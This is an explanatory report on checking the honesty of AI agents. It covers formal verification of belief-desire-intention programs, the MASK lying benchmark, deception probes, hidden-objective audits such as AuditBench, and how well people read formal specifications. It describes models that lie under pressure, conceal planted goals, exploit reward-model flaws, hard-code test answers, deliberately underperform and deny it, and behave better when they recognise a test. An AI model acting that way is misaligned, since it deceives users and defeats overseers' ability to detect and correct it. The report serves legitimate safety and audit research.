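Many paths lead to the same state, so a model checker doesn't have to follow each one to the end. If the agent has the same beliefs and unfinished plan as on an earlier path, the same things can happen next, so the checker can stop there. At the end of any cycle, the dishonest program is at one of four points: no question yet, goal adopted, log line written, or answer sent. With eight sets of percepts, that makes at most 32 states, however long the agent runs.

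Merging helps with long runs but not with large numbers of percepts. An agent that tracks ten parcels, with three percepts each, can have the same 1.07 billion combinations in a single cycle, and none can be merged because they are all different. Memory also limits merging. If the agent counts the questions it has answered, two states that would otherwise be identical can differ, and the checker has to explore both.

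### What researchers have proved

Dennis and colleagues give the most detailed figures for their satellites, which fly in formation under a leader. "States" here includes both the agent's own states and the bookkeeping for the specification.

| What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite will believe it is holding its position, if planning and flying always succeed | 33 | 10 s |
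| The same, when one thruster can break but is always repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| When any of three thrusters can break, it will believe either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken, if planning succeeds | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader will believe that the group has moved from a square into a line, if all the satellites respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

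Although these programs are small, the checks found mistakes that simulation and testing had missed. One was that the satellite had no plan for what to do if it had already given up on a manoeuvre when it learned that a thruster had broken. No running times are reported for the cruise control agent, but AJPF proved that the car accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

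In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues studied vehicles that follow each other closely behind a human-driven leader. They proved, among other things, that if a vehicle never believes the leader has agreed to let it join, it never starts to change lane. The proof took around 12 hours in AJPF. AJPF couldn't verify the whole platoon, so they built a simplified model of a leader and three vehicles by hand and checked its timing in another tool, Uppaal, in under three seconds. They also left two procedures for communication delays out of the verified program because AJPF couldn't verify anything with them included.

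Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) also applied formal verification to ethical choices in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They put a robot, two simulated humans and a hole on a grid of 25 squares, and proved that the robot always reaches its target. They couldn't prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen in.

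The usual complaint about AJPF is that it is slow. Dennis, Fisher and Webster gave it six increasingly long specifications for a satellite leader. It took 5 minutes 25 seconds to check the first and 9 minutes 22 seconds to check the fifth, and it crashed on the sixth. When they exported the graph of states to Spin, an older and faster model checker, the sixth took 9 minutes 13 seconds, including 22 seconds in Spin. Nearly all the time goes into running the agent's code to build the graph. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) still describes AJPF as particularly slow, and notes that the largest case in an earlier comparison of tools had only 408 states.

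CAN-verify, built by Xu and colleagues, lets programmers who don't know temporal logic type requirements such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds", as long as they use the exact wording the tool expects. It showed that a drone that analysed dust and took photographs at the same time could fail at its task, apparently because the two jobs competed for memory. The tool's running time grows exponentially. For a robot patrolling a building, constructing the graph took a few seconds with few floors and a couple of hours as the number approached 20.

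Theorem proving avoids searching through states. Proof assistants, such as Isabelle and Lean, are programs that check each step of a mathematical proof. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) recommends looking at them because model checking may cover a group of agents no better than testing. Xu and colleagues mention one researcher, Jensen, who has applied Isabelle to BDI programs. AJPF is still in use, however. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) chooses a BDI agent partly because AJPF can check the code the agent will actually run.

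### Has anyone verified honesty?

Nobody appears to have proved that a BDI agent does not deceive. The closest result is in the satellite study, where Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that the messages a satellite sends to its leader "accurately portray its beliefs". They proved that a satellite reports that it is maintaining its position only if it believes that this is its position and that it is maintaining it:

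$$\Box\big(\mathbf{A}_{ag1}\,send(leader, maintaining) \rightarrow \mathbf{B}_{ag1}\,my\_position\_is(middle) \wedge \mathbf{B}_{ag1}\,maintaining(middle)\big)$$

(This shortens the message slightly.) The check covered 472 states and took 3 minutes 15 seconds. It applied the parcel agent's requirement to a real program, for one kind of message. A companion proof comes close to ruling out withholding. It shows that if planning and flying succeed, a satellite that has its place in the formation will eventually believe that it has reported to the leader.

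Neither proof covers what the satellite wants the leader to believe, so both concern sincerity rather than deception. The satellites also had no motive to deceive anyone. The proofs are valuable because the leader relies on these reports to decide whether the formation is complete.

Logicians have modelled lying in more depth. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) develops logics for how one agent's lie to another changes both agents' beliefs, but it leaves open how hard these logics would be to model check. Heidenreich describes a simpler approach that uses an agent's belief base to list every statement that would count as a lie or as bullshit given what the agent knows. An auditor could turn such a list into specifications like the one for the parcel agent. These would catch more false assertions but would still miss true statements that mislead.

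Researchers also haven't agreed on what to verify. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask which properties an ethical machine should have, and argue that collecting the values of the people affected isn't enough to guarantee that it behaves correctly. The parcel agent's program can pass one reasonable specification of honesty and fail another, so the result depends on which one is chosen.

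### What no checker can do

If an agent has finitely many states, a model checker will in principle always reach an answer, because the search has to end. AJPF assumes that this is so. But a BDI language can express agents with no such limit, for instance one that adds a new belief for every message it gets and never deletes any. Some plans also call on ordinary code, which can do anything a computer can:

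```
+asked(P)[source(C)]
   <- shop.run_m;                    // run some other program, M, to its end
      .send(C, tell, shipped(P)).    // then say "shipped", whatever the records show
```

Suppose M never changes the agent's beliefs and the parcel is still in the warehouse. This agent then makes a dishonest assertion if and only if M finishes. A checker that could always determine whether an agent is honest could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

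The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every agent, but it allows proofs about particular agents, and a shop can refuse to use any agent that its checker can't handle. However, a richer specification language can bring the same problem back. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) presents a logic for trust between agents whose behaviour is partly random, and proves that no algorithm can model check it in general, even for formulas about one agent's beliefs. Definitions of deception that depend on degrees of trust, as Donald's calculations about Ivan did, may have this problem.

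Learning is the bigger practical problem. A proof covers only the plan library that the checker examined, so it doesn't cover an agent that has since learned a new plan. Dennis and colleagues suggest that future agents might check new plans against their safety constraints before using them. If these checks took as long as those for the platoon, the agent would have to wait a long time before using each new plan.

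Another way is to verify only the part that chooses between plans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a system called ETHAN, in which a separate planner can propose new plans and marks each with the ethical principles it would violate. Model checking showed that the agent picks a plan that violates a principle only if all the other options are worse. This guarantee covers new plans, but it depends on the planner marking them correctly. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore claim only, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), that their agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the shop's case, the planner would have to mark the label message as misleading, which would require predicting what Ana would conclude from it.

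Recent work applies the same idea to agents that run on language models. *AgentSPEX* (2026) introduces a language for writing an agent's workflow as explicit steps, with conditions that each variable must meet before a step runs. A checker can then establish whether the agent followed the workflow. But the model still writes the text inside each step, so an agent could complete every step in order and still falsely tell Ana that her parcel had shipped.

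## How well can the honesty of end-to-end learned systems be checked?

Suppose the shop replaces its Jason agent with a large language model that reads the warehouse records and writes to customers. The new agent has no belief base or plan library for an auditor to inspect. If it tells Ana that her parcel has shipped, the auditor can question it, run classifiers on its internal activity, or test it experimentally for a hidden goal. These methods now catch many plain lies, but it is much harder to use them to show that a model is honest.

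### Asking with and without pressure

One way to test a model is to ask it about a fact when it has no reason to lie, and again when it does. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 scenarios for this. Each goes through three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, and the model replies.
2. In separate conversations, neutral prompts ask for the same fact three times. If it is a yes-or-no fact, two related questions follow. A model that contradicts itself counts as having no belief.
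3. Another language model works out what each reply commits the model to. If the statement made under pressure differs from the belief, the reply is a lie.

The test compares a model's statements with its own beliefs, so a model that is wrong about a fact can still pass. In early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts but tended to lie more. The automatic labels matched human ones in 86.4% of a sample. When Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time.

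Scores have risen a lot since then. The best model on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard has an honesty score of about 96 out of 100. However, the score counts every reply that isn't a lie, including evasive replies and those where the model had no stable belief. These make up roughly 25–35% of the total, so a model can do well by avoiding definite statements. *MASK* also leaves out lies of omission, so a shop agent that answered Ana with the true statement about the printed label would pass.

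Some developers also train for honesty and then measure the result with MASK, as xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes. The company's safety framework had earlier set a limit of 50% dishonesty on the benchmark. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, xAI announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9% a week after publishing the framework. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports far lower rates, 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. These come from a corrected version of the test that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, so they aren't comparable with Grok 2's 63%.

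One MASK scenario shows why that correction is reasonable. The model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. When Smith and colleagues gave this scenario to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and then assured the President that all was well. MASK would label this a lie, but it reads like fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that can recognise a test might also behave better in it than in ordinary use.

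### Reading lies from a network's activity

Probes don't depend on the model's answers being candid. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a recipe that many later studies use. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

1. Feed the model a simple fact, such as one about blue whales, after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person. Feed it the same fact after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
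2. Record the activations, the numbers inside one layer of the network, as it processes the sentence. Leave out the last few words, so that the probe can't simply learn whether the sentence is true.
3. Fit a classifier that tells the two conditions apart.

For activations $h$, the classifier computes

$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

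The 2025 probes scored above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests, but they also flagged fiction and harmless role-play. Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from a smaller model, and the average score fell to 0.689. On MASK questions about well-known facts, the score was 0.374, which means the probes usually rated lies as more honest than honest answers. The wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the variation between probes. Choosing the best wording for each set raised the average to 0.797, but to do this an auditor would need to know what kind of lie to expect.

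*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a similar problem. Its probes averaged between 0.41 and 0.48 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, while probes trained and tested on the same kind averaged 0.93. The activations therefore contained the information, but probes trained on other lies had learned the wrong pattern.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to fix this with more data and more complex probes, which read several layers and many words at once. They trained the probes on up to 152,980 conversations from 28 sources. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing another, the best probe scored 0.987, and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977. The gap was wider when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. On one large model, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points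 more of the suspect steps than a language model used as a monitor.

The same probes detected some lies that nobody could have spotted from the text. They scored between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, a setting in which Alan Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective earlier in 2026. Hollinsworth and colleagues did about as well with a simpler method: they asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median score was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

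One of the eight models steers business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When the user appeared to be a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a 2% false-alarm rate. When the user appeared to be on the free tier, it caught only 2%, no more than its false-alarm rate, so an auditor who tested only the free tier would miss the deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona may not "believe" it has the goal.

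If lies are rare, even a 2% false alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose the shop's model sends 100,000 messages, of which 100 are lies, and a probe performs as well as the one for business customers. It would flag 94 of the lies and about 2,000 honest messages, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. The shop could use the probe to choose messages for closer inspection, but it couldn't treat a flag as proof of a lie.

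These probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes are false, so they don't target the printed label. *AgentDecept* (2026) goes further by separately targeting falsification, concealment and equivocation in agents' reports about their work.

### Does a truth probe read beliefs?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann questioned whether probes detect what a language model believes. They tested a probe that could tell true statements from false ones on the negations of the same statements, and it misclassified them, as Natarajan and colleagues recount. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France should disbelieve that it isn't, so the probe wasn't tracking belief. Levinstein and Herrmann also worried more generally that a probe could do well in tests by detecting something else true statements tend to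 have in common, such as being widely accepted.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly this can mislead an auditor. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true number and the expected answer are always the same. A probe that has seen only conversations with allies could therefore be measuring either one. With a rival they are always opposite, so for this probe

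$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

One model learned to lie to the rival every time. A truth probe trained only on its conversations with allies scored 0.006 on its conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be read from the activations, although an auditor with only the first probe might have concluded that it was hidden or missing. In another experiment, two probes that were both perfect on honest answers scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

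The shop could easily make this mistake if the auditor trains a probe only on honest messages, where "the parcel has shipped" and "the right thing to tell the customer is that it has shipped" always go together. The probe might then detect what the model intends to say rather than what it believes. Adding known lies to the training data separates the two, but the auditor first has to obtain those lies. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the secret number, so even the successful probe may have detected a copy of that number rather than anything like a belief.

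Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) answered Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment by finding that truth and negation appear as separate patterns in the activations, and that a probe using both can handle negated statements. But when Moustafa and colleagues tested such a probe on new kinds of lies, it averaged only 0.48.

Another reply is that a belief doesn't have to be stored in one readable place. Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. On this view, a probe is one source of evidence among several. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed that, to count as a belief, something inside a network should be accurate and coherent, work the same way across topics, and affect what the model does. Evidence of that effect is often missing. Jayabahu, for example, tested what a probe could read but not whether the model used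 it.

### Looking for a planted goal

A probe needs a statement to examine, but an auditor may not know what a model is hiding. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find out. They taught a model about flaws in the automatic scoring that developers use in training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it hadn't been trained to exploit. Four teams who knew nothing about this investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internals and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

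An exercise like this works only once per team, because afterwards the team knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the people with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or flattering every user, and then trained the models not to reveal it. The investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if at least one is correct.

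| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a version of the model altered to be more "honest" | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many openings for the model's own answers to continue | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many fragments of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

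The altered model hindered the investigation because it often reported faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following them up. The best methods got the model to write something other than its usual answers. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue.

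The results also depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Average success was 22.2% on the models hardest to audit, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that developed a hidden goal by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such a goal might be harder to find than one planted by brief extra training.

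### Tools that put activations into words

The investigator in *AuditBench* had an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many "features", each of which researchers can label with a phrase.

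The tools that look inside the model sometimes helped a great deal. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the features and 14 with the oracle. However, two of the methods that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15.

An investigator may also fail to follow up on a good description. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. On models with the stronger training against confession, tools that read or altered activations did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

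An auditor also has to decide whether to believe the description. Hollinsworth and colleagues used oracles to investigate why their probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose and deny it. They concluded that the probe was probably right, because the model didn't necessarily believe it had this goal. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the probe's score rose to 0.93. That supports their conclusion, but it also shows how hard it is to tell whether a probe missed a lie or the model wasn't lying.

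### Where would the test cases come from?

Smith and colleagues point out a shortage of examples known to be deceptive. This is a problem for every deception detector. To label such examples, researchers need to know what the model believed and intended, and a reliable way to find that out would already give them most of a detector.

Biologists face a similar problem with animals, but they can usually guess what an animal wants. If a dog wants food and walks past a bowl, it probably hasn't noticed the bowl. With a language model, both the goal and the belief are uncertain, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. A chatbot also does little except produce text, so researchers have few actions to compare with its statements.

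A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a deception detector that didn't flag it gave the correct result.

They considered several ways around the problem:

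- **Train a belief into the model.** Researchers still have to check that the model acquired the belief, which is harder if they have also trained it to hide it.
- **Take the labels from the model's chain of thought**, the text in which it works through a problem. A detector tested this way might recognise only deception that the model has spelled out.
- **Look for known falsehoods instead of deception.** Hollinsworth and colleagues do this, and it removes the need to establish intent. It doesn't settle whether a model playing a part believes what it says.
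- **Hope that detectors trained on simple lies also catch complicated ones.** They may, but researchers need examples of the complicated ones to find out.

None of this shows that probes don't work. The SHADE-Arena results are better evidence than most because the agents took real steps towards a task that the user had not asked for, although the researchers had instructed them to do so. An agent that chose to deceive its users without such instructions might differ internally, and nobody has a collection of such agents to test probes on.

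### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

Formal verification of neural networks avoids test cases altogether. The usual property is that small changes to an input don't change the network's decision. For a network $f$, an input $x_0$ and a maximum change $\varepsilon$ to each number in the input, this is

$$\forall x:\; \lVert x - x_0\rVert_{\infty} \le \varepsilon \;\rightarrow\; \text{decision}(f(x)) = \text{decision}(f(x_0))$$

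Suppose the warehouse has a tiny network that looks at the brightness of two spots on a photo and decides whether a parcel has a label. It computes the score

$$s = 3\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) - 0.4$$

and answers "label" if the score is positive. For a photo with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the score is 0.8. If each brightness can change by up to 0.1, the difference between them is at least $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, and the score is at least $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The answer is therefore "label" for every such photo, and there are infinitely many of them. With changes of up to 0.2, both spots could have a brightness of 0.4, which gives a score of −0.4 and the opposite answer.

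Larger networks have many layers of such calculations, and the work of proving a property can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons. Some of these properties covered whole regions of inputs, such as every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower. These networks were far smaller than today's language models, which have billions of adjustable numbers.

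The main obstacle to proving honesty is defining it formally for a network, more than the network's size. Resistance to small changes is the wrong property to prove, because "has shipped" and "has not shipped" differ by one word and an honest agent should answer them differently. The proof would need a requirement similar to the Jason agent's, that whenever the network asserts that the parcel has shipped, it believes this. For Jason, "believes" meant that a statement was in a list, but nobody has an agreed formula that picks out a network's beliefs from its activations.

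An auditor could put a probe in the formula instead. A successful proof would show that, for any input in the range, the network never asserts a statement the probe marks as disbelieved. If the probe measured the expected answer, as in Jayabahu's game, a dishonest network could pass even though the proof was valid.

### Judging the whole system

These problems are unsolved, but developers still have to decide whether to release a model. They can weigh its test results against its capabilities and likely uses, as xAI did for the coding model with the 71.9% dishonesty rate on MASK.

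According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI argued in the model card that the overall risk was low because the model had weaker dual-use capabilities (abilities that could also serve harmful ends) than Grok 4. xAI added that the MASK results weren't a serious concern for now because it didn't expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. The post calls these arguments excuses. Neither shows that the model is honest, and a low-risk verdict based on weak capabilities will need revisiting as the models improve.

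On the four tasks for an auditor, learned systems currently score as follows:

| Task | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find what the system believes | Fair | Neutral questions and probes often work, but the answer can change with the prompt or persona |
| Find what it is trying to bring about | Poor | Investigators miss many planted goals, and unplanted ones may be harder to find |
| Compare both with what it says | Fair for false statements, poor for misleading true ones | Most tests and probes look only for falsehoods |
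| Show that nothing relevant lies outside the part examined | Fail | No method covers every input, and no proof yet expresses honesty |

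## Can people understand an explicit model well enough to check it?

The shop agent has been easy to read so far because it has only three plans, a handful of beliefs and a one-line specification. Real agents have more of each, and an auditor can misread even a short specification. Researchers have rarely tested how often this happens. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic, the notation behind AJPF's specifications, as interpretable by people. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

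### Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test, showing 62 people maps of a simple capture-the-flag game in which the red players never moved. Each map came with a specification that limited what the blue players could do, written in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical quantities to ordinary temporal logic. Each participant judged 30 specifications, choosing whether every plan that obeys the specification wins, no plan can obey it, or some plan that obeys it loses.

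The participants were right 45% of the time. Random guessing would get a third right, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The participants also tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. An auditor with this bias would tend to approve the agents that most need to be rejected.

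The specifications appeared as formulas, English text or decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications were also short, equivalent to a paragraph of text at most, Siu told MIT News (2023).

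The following invented specification has the same form. A robot starts at (0, 0) and moves one square at a time. Its goal is at (5, 0), and it loses if it comes within one square of an opponent at (3, 3).

$$G_{[0,10]}(y \le 1)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,30]}(x = 5 \wedge y = 0)$$

$G_{[0,10]}$ means "at every step from 0 to 10", and $F_{[0,30]}$ means "at some step from 0 to 30". The robot must therefore stay in the bottom two rows until step 10 and reach the goal by step 30. It could obey this specification and still lose if it waits at the start until step 10, walks up to (3, 2), right next to the opponent, and reaches the goal at step 19. Someone who pictures the robot going straight along the bottom row, which takes five steps, may miss this plan and approve the specification. Changing the 10 to a 30 would fix the specification.

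Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants made this mistake: they looked for one winning plan when they should have considered all the plans.

In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples would help. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols, this time with only two possible answers, valid and invalid. Some participants simply answered. Others first had to draw paths that obeyed the specification, either three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". For some of those who drew paths, software rejected any path that broke the rules.

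| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths first | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths first, with software checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. People did about equally well on valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards approval didn't reappear.

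When a specification allowed the robot to lose, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They seem to have understood the rules well enough to find three real wins and then concluded that the robot couldn't lose. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. An auditor could similarly assume that the agent wants to deceive and look for a way its rules would let it.

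A model checker would make none of these mistakes, so it should do the checking whenever somebody can write the aim down precisely. People are needed for aims that are hard to write that way, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for such aims. The parcel agent's honesty requirement shows that a rule against plain lies can be written precisely. A rule against misleading customers is harder to write precisely, like the one about cyclists.

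### What people find easier

Judging one run of an agent seems easier than judging every run that its rules allow. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers decided whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants were right more often than the capture-the-flag players, though they also had more training and fewer answers to choose from. An auditor who reads the agent's saved state for a single message has the easier kind of task.

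People who know some logic still make mistakes that would matter in an audit. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built an online tutor whose users had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025, 23% of them wrongly. The most common misconception was to assume that a formula meant "always" when it didn't include that operator. Suppose somebody left the box, which means "always", out of the parcel agent's honesty requirement:

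$$\mathbf{A}_{shop}\,send(ana, shipped(17)) \rightarrow \mathbf{B}_{shop}\,shipped(17)$$

Without the box, the requirement applies only to the first moment of the run, before the agent has sent anything, so the lying agent would pass. An auditor who assumed the "always" was there wouldn't see why.

With good tools, even people with no training in logic can do well. The participants in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) successfully read and wrote formal queries about how an agent behaved among other cars. Their main errors were mixing up "behind" and "in front of" and ignoring the constraints in a query.

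Another option is to spare people the formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that works like this:

1. The user describes in English what a formula should mean.
2. A language model, or some other method, produces several candidate formulas.
3. The tool computes examples on which the candidates disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each one.
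4. The tool drops candidates that conflict with the user's answers, until one or none is left.

In one study, the candidate formulas were regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. For a problem about calendar dates, every candidate was wrong. Only 26% of the people who read the candidates on their own noticed this, compared with 66–70% of those who used a tool that had them judge examples. On a problem about variable names, the tool raised accuracy only from 50% to 58%, which could be chance. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in temporal logic, the tool enabled novices to match people who had training. The novices typically judged between 8 and 13 examples per problem.

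PICK's method would expose the missing box in the honesty requirement. A run in which the agent says nothing at first and lies later satisfies the requirement without the box but violates it with the box. The tool could show that run to the auditor, who could reject it without knowing temporal logic.

Language models can also explain an explicit model in conversation, but people may like the explanations more than they benefit from them. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) had 131 people plan a family's afternoon with a planning program. About half got explanations from fixed templates, and the rest could talk to a language model that translated between them and the planner. The second group rated the explanations as more helpful, but its plans scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 out of 27 compared with 20.5 for the first group. The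 researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, which is much weaker than today's best models, so a newer model might improve people's plans more.

### Does seeing how a model works help people notice its errors?

It can have the opposite effect, according to experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). They asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments using a very simple model, a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others saw only its estimate.

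People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't make better use of it. People who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the model's large errors. For example, the model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers attribute this difficulty to information overload, because people who were studying the weights paid less attention to the strange apartment. In a later experiment, the disadvantage largely went away when the researchers pointed out the unusual features.

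This suggests that an auditor should start with only part of the agent's state. A tool could first show that the agent is about to send `shipped(17)` and doesn't believe it, and show its other beliefs and plans only on request.

### When there is too much to read

Even a small model can have more consequences than anyone wants to read. In Fouilhé and colleagues' planning task, the 19 goals conflicted with each other in 224 different ways. With large symbolic systems, nobody can read the model itself either.

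Around 1980, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using a program called XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the parts fitted together. The program, which was a commercial success, consisted of if-then rules that an engineer could read individually. It started with fewer than a thousand rules. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had over 6,200, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was getting harder. At that rate, about a dozen rules changed every working day, so an auditor's findings would soon be out of date.

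An engineer also couldn't tell from reading a rule when XCON would use it. If several rules matched, the program favoured those that matched the newest data or had more specific conditions. A new rule with one extra condition could therefore override an old one in some cases without changing its text. If a shop agent worked like this and had thousands of rules, somebody could add a dishonest rule for customers who had cancelled before. An auditor who found the honest rule would have no reason to suspect that the agent didn't use it for those customers.

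Cyc is much larger. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write it down, and it has grown to tens of millions of statements. At ten seconds per statement, reading 25 million of them would take one person about 35 years of full-time work.

Reading the statements in an explicit model one at a time might not reveal much. *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) retells an anecdote about Cyc processing a story in which a man called Fred shaves with an electric razor. Cyc contained the information that people have no electrical parts, but it treated "Fred while shaving" as something that included the razor, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. A reviewer would have approved the statement about electrical parts because it is true. The problem appeared only when Cyc combined that statement with a description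 of Fred that included the razor.

Cyc also divides its statements into contexts, and statements in different contexts may contradict each other, since something can be true in a novel and false in history. If a shop agent stored its beliefs this way, an auditor might find `shipped(17)` in one context and its negation in another. To tell whether the agent lied, the auditor would have to know which context the agent was using when it answered Ana.

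### A complete record that explains nothing

Some explicit systems, such as chess endgame tablebases, have simple rules but still produce decisions that nobody can follow. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a tablebase is a complete and correct record of the result of perfect play from every position with a given set of pieces. To build one, a program starts from every possible checkmate with those pieces and works backwards.

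In 1991, Lewis Stiller's program found a position with a rook and a knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to force a decisive capture. The chess writer Tim Krabbé found the moves beyond comprehension and wrote that a grandmaster would be no better at such endgames than someone who had learned chess the day before. The tablebase can justify a particular move only by showing that the alternatives take longer or don't win. There may be no reason of the kind people normally want, such as "this traps the knight", which would also help them with the next position.

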